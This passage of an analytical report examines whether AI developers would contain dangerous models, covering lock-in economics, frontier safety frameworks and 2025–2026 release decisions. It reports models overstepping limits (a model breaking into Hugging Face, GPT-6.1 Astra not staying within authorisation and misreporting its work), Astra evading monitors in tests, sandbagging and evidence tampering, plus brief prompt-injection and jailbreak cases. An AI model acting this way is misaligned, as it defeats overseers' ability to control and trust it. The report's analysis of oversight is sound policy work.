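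Competition raises the developer's threshold. If containing the model sends customers to a rival and costs the developer another 5, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. Rivals can also make containment less useful. A disaster caused by one company might bring strict rules for the whole industry, so a developer that contains its own model could still suffer from a competitor's. If containment prevents only half of the developer's risk, the total risk has to exceed 30% before it acts.

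| Situation | Cost of containment | Loss counted | Risk above which containment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before integration | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Developer, after integration | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Developer, after integration, losing customers to rivals | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Everyone affected, after integration | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |

All these figures are invented. An agreement among developers to contain their models together would remove the loss of customers to rivals but not the switching cost. In this example, it would lower the threshold from 15% to 10%, still five times what it was before integration. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that could coordinate action across the world, including slowing frontier development when needed. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi predicted that companies which design agents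 to keep people in control will face "dramatic competitive pressures" to compromise. This prediction is about rivals and could come true even if switching cost nothing.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is for customers to change their AI arrangements. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm writing its own software with AI can change suppliers fairly easily, since several offer comparable capabilities and the firm can take its code with it. This seems to weaken the case for lock-in, though a firm that can easily change suppliers may not be able to do without a connected model altogether. If customers can easily replace one connected model with another, a developer that restricts its model when others don't will lose them quickly. Easy switching can therefore make containment more expensive for a company acting alone, even though its customers suffer less.

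### Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that writers on path dependence conflate three claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and continues for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people make or keep an inferior choice even though a better one is known and feasible after counting all the costs of arranging it.

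Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that choices often persist harmlessly, and that people often regret choices for reasons they could not have foreseen. They doubted that avoidable errors are common, because people who know of a better option and would gain from it have a reason to pay for the change. They also rejected the favourite examples of such errors. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis considered the whole QWERTY story highly problematic. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also found that the layout met its users' needs highly efficiently.

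Video recorders are a better guide to how an early lead can disappear. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS went on sale there in 1977. VHS tapes recorded for longer, which buyers wanted, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis found no good evidence that Betamax was the better format. For AI, this suggests that isolated models could displace connected ones if they offered something customers valued, such as better protection for confidential data. Displacing them would be harder if the isolated models' main advantage was safety for other people.

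David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the three-part classification was of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. The classification is still helpful here because people who say AI is locked in may mean any of the three. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that early technical and governance choices leave durable traces in later AI systems. Taken alone, this is a claim about lasting effects, which few people would dispute.

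The lock-in hypothesis holds if developers sensibly connected weak models without knowing how soon strong ones would arrive, and then found containment too expensive. Lasting effects alone are not enough, but developers need not have made an avoidable mistake. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, its April 2025 policy on catastrophic risks, partly supports this account. OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy, and that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

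The same document described OpenAI as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. After April 2025, the company therefore could not plausibly claim to be surprised if it soon wanted to restrict a model. If it kept encouraging customers to depend on connections that would be hard to withdraw, when it could have made them easier to withdraw at reasonable cost, that might count as an avoidable error. A critic would still have to show that this alternative was feasible.

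Liebowitz and Margolis's main reason for optimism is weaker for AI than for keyboards or video recorders. In one of their examples, firms choose between two towns, and each firm benefits from having others nearby. Whoever owns the land in the better town can subsidise the first arrivals and recover the money from later rents. With 100 firms expected, a single landowner there could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, against 1,450 in the worse town. Containing a dangerous model has no equivalent owner, because the people it would protect are scattered and mostly unaware of the decision, so no company can easily charge them. A government could act for them through liability rules or subsidies, but by the economists' own test the costs of doing so count too.

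### The argument for gradual deployment

Early connection may also make later containment easier. In a 2023 statement arguing for gradual release, OpenAI said that this approach would give institutions time to put regulation in place, and that developers needed "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In a passage that Scott Alexander quoted in his essay about the statement, OpenAI also said that deploying less powerful versions would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI said that its experience with iterative deployment had already helped it improve its technical and procedural safety infrastructure.

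Path dependence also applies to safeguards. A developer that has served connected models for years may have monitoring systems, staff who recognise misuse, a procedure for reporting incidents and the ability to suspend a single customer. A developer whose first connected model is a dangerous one would have to build all this in a hurry. Some of these tools also become more useful as more people adopt them. For example, each member of an incident-reporting scheme will learn more if the scheme has twenty members than if it has two.

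Experience can make *p* in the decision rule more accurate, so that the developer is less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. It can also lower the cost of containment by making containment more selective. If good monitoring lets a developer withdraw one dangerous function instead of the whole connection, the cost might fall from 10 to 3 and the threshold from 10% to 3%, which would reverse most of the effect of integration in the example.

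Developers gain this experience through the same process that makes customers dependent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it, expand its use and embed it in social and economic life. Gradual deployment therefore reduces the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma but makes the technology harder to control. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on choosing between technologies, found in simulations that stronger learning effects tend to bring lock-in sooner and make lock-in to an inferior technology more likely. As developers learn to run connected models well, connected use becomes more attractive, and isolated use falls further behind because nobody is practising it.

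Monitoring can also replace containment. This may be reasonable, since effective monitoring lowers the risk of leaving a model connected. But a monitoring system developed on weak models might miss what a strong one does, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from deployed systems also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument could still be right, but OpenAI would have reason to make it under either the risk-sensitive or the commercial-pressure hypothesis.

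The argument for gradual deployment is strongest where developers use the early period to practise restricting models as well as connecting them. A company that regularly withdraws tools from some products, tests whether customers can manage without them, and allows for such withdrawals in its contracts will know how disruptive containment is and will probably have made it less so. Only adding connections would teach the company much about misuse but little about how to disconnect.

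### Signs of lock-in

Lock-in can explain a developer's decision only if substantial integration came before the danger threshold. Researchers can check this by comparing when customers and the developer's own staff came to depend on connected models with when the developer first rated a model dangerous. If most of the integration came afterwards, the developer added to its own switching costs while knowing about the danger, which looks more like commercial pressure. Even if the integration came first, that alone would not establish lock-in, because a widely used connection may still be easy to remove.

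Switching costs must also be high, and they must be measured separately from the value of the connection. A profitable connection that a developer could withdraw in an afternoon has high value (*V*) but low switching costs (*S*), and keeping it is ordinary commercial behaviour. Outages, withdrawn features and moves to restricted versions show how long customers take to recover and what they have to rebuild. The best comparison is between existing customers and new ones. If a restriction harms both about equally, the harm comes from losing a useful function. If it harms existing customers much more, the difference is a rough measure of the switching costs that integration has added.

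The most direct evidence would be a case in which a developer judged containment desirable but did not carry it out because of the cost of undoing existing arrangements. A dated risk assessment recommending isolation, followed by a decision to keep the connection for the sake of current products, would be hard to explain otherwise. Such documents rarely become public. A company's later claim that it had no choice is much weaker evidence than what it wrote before the decision, since a developer that only wanted the revenue would also have reason to blame its customers' dependence.

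## What developers promised, and whether they can tell when a model is dangerous

Safety frameworks are an exception to this secrecy, because in them developers publish danger thresholds and the safeguards required at each, usually before any of their models reaches one. A risk-sensitive developer should be willing to state in advance when it would restrict a model, and should keep that commitment even when doing so becomes expensive. A developer that follows only profit might also publish a framework to reassure customers and regulators, but it would prefer vague thresholds, cheap safeguards and wording it can change later.

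### How if-then commitments work

The basic promise is that if a model can do something dangerous, the developer will have certain protections in place. Holden Karnofsky argued for such "if-then commitments" in 2024. People can accept them without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who thinks AI will never help make a biological weapon gives up nothing by promising to act if it does.

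The idea goes back to at least 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a forum essay by someone who developed it that year with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4. The writer's first goal was to make developers work urgently on protections. If a company has said that training a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections, it must build them in time, stop, or break its word.

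For this to work, the developer needs a reliable test of whether a model has reached the threshold, and it has to accept a consequence if the protections aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. Eight include conditions for halting development plans, while those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. All twelve describe how the developer can change its own policy.

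### What each threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

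The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth is the automation of AI research.

| Developer and threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
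| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical in any of the three | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users only, tests of the filters, security controls |
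| Anthropic: help with novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Anthropic: possible sabotage by AI systems | Published reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how Anthropic monitors them |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review |

None of these thresholds requires a developer to take a model off the internet. Most of the safeguards address misuse by customers or theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers limit misuse with filters and vetting, and they guard the weights because a thief could run a copy without any restrictions. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still give the model access to thousands of customers' email accounts.

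OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest, since a full halt to development is more drastic than disconnection. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified the safeguards that would let development resume, so the clause mostly committed it to stop and work them out. OpenAI also warned that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could weaken OpenAI's ability to track and limit every other risk. It attached safeguards against misalignment to the High cybersecurity threshold but not to the other two High thresholds.

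Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic was among the companies whose models got into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic does recommend that the industry restrict and monitor AI systems inside companies where sabotage is a risk, but it doesn't commit to following its industry recommendations if other companies don't.

Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" in a similar way. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it tries to address risks in proportion to their severity and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added another kind of threshold, "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed this change and a stronger security standard, but criticised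 the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

A developer could therefore keep all its promises and still connect a model it rates dangerous. How much such a release counts against risk sensitivity depends on how good the safeguards are, as in the worked example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, argued that OpenAI had committed itself to little because it had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

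Developers also choose which dangers their frameworks cover. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, planning to handle it through rules on model behaviour and product use instead. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as the company no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

### An outside grading

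In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for every criterion would have scored 54%.

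The median score for "risk treatment", which covers the safeguards themselves, was 21%. Its criteria include "containment measures", but the graders meant security controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. That is much narrower than what this report means by containment. A company could score well on those measures without limiting a model's web access at all.

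The graders found that measures against loss of control over AI were particularly underdeveloped, and that companies mostly described research directions rather than actual measures. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word.

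The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since the aviation and nuclear industries had decades to develop theirs. The graders also scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written. But if outsiders can't tell from a framework what its developer will do, the framework's existence is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

Fining developers who break their promises could make the promises more informative, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained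 the foundation and included internal practices beyond what the law requires.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge

Anthropic's policy once contained the clearest if-then commitment of the three. The company promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, and it reaffirmed this promise in October 2024. On 24 February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise.

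Anthropic explained that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one developer stopped to build protections while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

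Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are handling them safely, it will delay until it handles its own as safely. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, when the temptation to skip safeguards would be greatest. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

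Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, it must compare its own models and protections with theirs. When this argument plays a major part, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. These reports could become a dated record that helps distinguish between the hypotheses, though Anthropic writes them itself.

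In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi was harsher, writing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

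A company sincerely concerned about risk could accept Anthropic's argument, because under the decision rule above, containment is worth less to a developer if its rivals' models remain dangerous. But the argument is also convenient for a company under commercial pressure, and the timing is another reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models. The earlier policy had separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The new table has only the second, more demanding threshold, though its row on sabotage addresses much of the risk behind the first.

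Whatever the motive, the rewrite weakens the simple version of the reply, because the developer with the highest-graded framework now says that whether it would hold back a highly capable model depends partly on its competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already allowed something milder. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

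Later in 2026, after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

### OpenAI starts again

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI considered it obsolete for systems that could hack on their own.

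OpenAI's new rules started with monitoring, which the company made mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Automated classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company stops the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the added computing power at roughly 20% for the work being monitored.

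OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

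By the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were also asking for shared rules. They proposed that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that common standards were meant to protect cautious companies from losing out to competitors, the same problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

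OpenAI's rules thus became stricter while its models became more dangerous, as the risk-sensitive hypothesis predicts. Using a fifth more computing power costs money, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have promised something cheaper. But OpenAI acted after a public break-in, when even a purely commercial company would have had to respond. It also seems not to have published the new framework by early December, so some of the strictest measures rested on blog posts, which it could revise more easily than a formal policy.

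### Whether developers can recognise a dangerous model

Every if-then commitment depends on the developer noticing that the "if" has come true. OpenAI did not notice this with the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The reply depends on developers relaxing safeguards only when models really are weak, but OpenAI relaxed them here by mistake.

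The usual measurements are also reaching their upper limits. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Above that limit, the test can show that a model is very capable without measuring how much more capable the next one is.

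OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a measure that keeps rising. Perplexity tracks how well a model predicts the next words of a text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures depend on the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

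Thresholds for AI research raise a different problem, because nobody can directly observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. If AI tools doubled researchers' output but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall rate level, the doubled output would not count under the July wording. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admitted that this has been hard to put into practice.

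A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on safety tests than it would in real use. OpenAI's approach is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Anthropic warned that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It added that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the people judging it must consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

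A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Then 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 40% of them, 12 dangerous models pass, and the chance rises to 14%. A developer that applies strong safeguards unless the chance is below 10% ought to restrict models that pass this weaker test. If it doesn't know that the test has become weaker, it will still believe the figure is 5% and let them through. (The numbers are invented.)

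On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that may notice what the company misses: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to examine whether the company would detect a model that was covertly working against it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi pointed out that the programme still falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

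### Declaring a threshold as a precaution

Developers have partly dealt with this uncertainty by adding safeguards unless tests show that a model has not reached a threshold, rather than waiting for tests to show that it has. Anthropic wrote a version of this into its policy in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In May 2025, it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, when it said that the model might have reached the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

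This practice gives the reply some support. A developer that wanted an excuse to continue could have used the same uncertainty to argue that nobody had proved any danger. Astra's case also suggests that such declarations aren't always excessive, since later tests confirmed the first judgement.

If a developer releases a model with a precautionary rating and nothing goes wrong, its defenders can still call the model weak, saying that the rating was "only a precaution" and that the model was probably harmless. Under the definitions used here, a model whose developer can't rule out the danger is no longer weak, but it may not be strong either. What the developer does with such a model is still informative, because the developer must decide while believing that the danger may be real.

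A declaration's weight as evidence also depends on what the developer gives up by making it. Suppose the declaration leads only to extra filters, and a risk-sensitive developer would make it with probability 0.8 and a commercially driven one with probability 0.6. In the earlier example, it would lower the probability of commercial pressure from 52% to 45%. If the declaration instead stops work on the model for weeks, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, it would lower that probability to 27%. A sceptic would add that calling a model dangerous advertises how powerful it is, which makes declarations that lead only to extra filters more attractive to a company mainly interested in sales.

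Precaution also can't help with a model that nobody suspects. That requires a rule that applies whatever the tests show, and OpenAI adopted one in 2026. It wrote in its November post that, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach was to train frontier models "with no live internet access". OpenAI did not tie this to a High or Critical rating, so the rule covers a frontier model whose abilities it has misjudged. But the rule covers only training, and OpenAI still gives models broader access once they move into internal use and release.

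## Release decisions for models rated dangerous

Caution and revenue conflict most directly when a developer decides whether to release a finished model. From July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions about models they had described as dangerous or possibly dangerous.

### OpenAI's first precautionary ratings

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for customers using a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to their data, such as files in Google Drive. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

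OpenAI did limit some of the agent's connections, but because of a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent will read and obey them. To make these attacks less harmful, OpenAI let code in the terminal send only requests to fetch images and certain datasets. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory and made the agent pause in a logged-in email or bank account if the user stopped watching. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these limits. The agent could still use the browser to buy things and send emails once the user had confirmed.

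ChatGPT agent was also not consistently better than Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, at resisting hidden instructions. In one set of tests, the instructions told the agent to find private data and pass it on. ChatGPT agent ignored them in 67% of cases, and a version of Operator did so in 75%. These figures exclude the other protections around the model, but OpenAI acknowledged that an attack could do more damage than before because the agent had access to more tools at once.

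OpenAI connected a model it had rated High for biological risk to the web and to people's accounts on the day it launched, so a danger rating did not by itself lead to disconnection. The release is only slight evidence that commercial pressure, rather than sensitivity to risk, drives such decisions. The rating was about people seeking help with a weapon, and a model without a browser could still answer them from what it had learned in training. A careful developer might reasonably rely on filters instead.

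OpenAI treated the cybersecurity risk of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent it released on 5 February 2026, in much the same way. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule the danger out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Security professionals could apply to a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to continue high-risk work. OpenAI also invited some researchers to ask for more permissive models.

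If the classifiers flagged an unvetted customer as suspicious, OpenAI could send the customer's request to the older GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, said the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The restriction is therefore weak evidence of caution, because even a developer interested mainly in sales would lose little by adopting it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was also offering $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

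### Anthropic keeps a model from the public

Anthropic went much further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to selected partners through *Project Glasswing*, a programme for securing critical software. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of the same class safely and at scale.

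Anthropic strictly limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but the approved partners could use it on their own software and did not have to keep it in a sealed environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that organisations on an approved list could use the model through Amazon's ordinary cloud service for AI models.

This decision is evidence of risk sensitivity, particularly because Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company seems to have held the model back without a published rule requiring it to. If a risk-sensitive developer would do this with probability 0.5 and a commercially driven one with probability 0.15, the probability of commercial pressure falls from the 52% in the earlier worked example to 25%. If the publicity and the goodwill of large companies with early access raise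 the commercially driven developer's probability to 0.35, the probability of commercial pressure falls only to 43%.

OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work that refused fewer requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that OpenAI was giving access to thousands of vetted users, while Anthropic had limited Mythos to eleven organisations. The difference suggests rivalry, but a company concerned about risk could also have given GPT-5.4-Cyber to more people, because the same article described Mythos as the more powerful model.

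### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying Mythos-class model. It sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and released Mythos 5, which had fewer, to vetted partners. By then Anthropic had expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic had earlier made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In recent tests, Mythos had taken only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw.

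Anthropic seems to have taken that condition seriously. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said had "real costs for us with customers". Those costs make the release look more like risk sensitivity than OpenAI's rerouting of a few requests does.

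Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

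Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

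Anthropic acted under an order it opposed, so the suspension is poor evidence of what the company would choose. It is better evidence about lock-in, because it shows that a developer can withdraw a popular connected model from all its customers at once. But customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models still worked, so this was a much easier test than withdrawing a model after two years would be.

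The government soon influenced another release. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". This restricted release is therefore little or no evidence of developers' caution.

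### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming its Critical rating in cybersecurity. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless described Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme received it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

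OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards. It first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to security teams through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

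That would still be a weak barrier by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI had other classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts, so the figure only illustrates why refusals need to be backed by other safeguards.

OpenAI also applied monitoring similar to its internal monitoring to all external work in which Astra used tools, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But when OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions in the first place.

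A careful developer confident in these safeguards might have made the same decision. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sell the functions it restricted. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. By vetting security teams, OpenAI kept the functions away from most attackers while selling them to some of the customers who wanted them most.

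In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quoted the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Limits on customers would not solve this problem, so the risk-sensitive hypothesis predicts that OpenAI would withhold the whole model. A commercially driven company might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and because OpenAI was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in.

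OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model it released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement. In a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI sold both new models in ChatGPT and Codex and to outside developers, and Sol cost developers a quarter as much as the new Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

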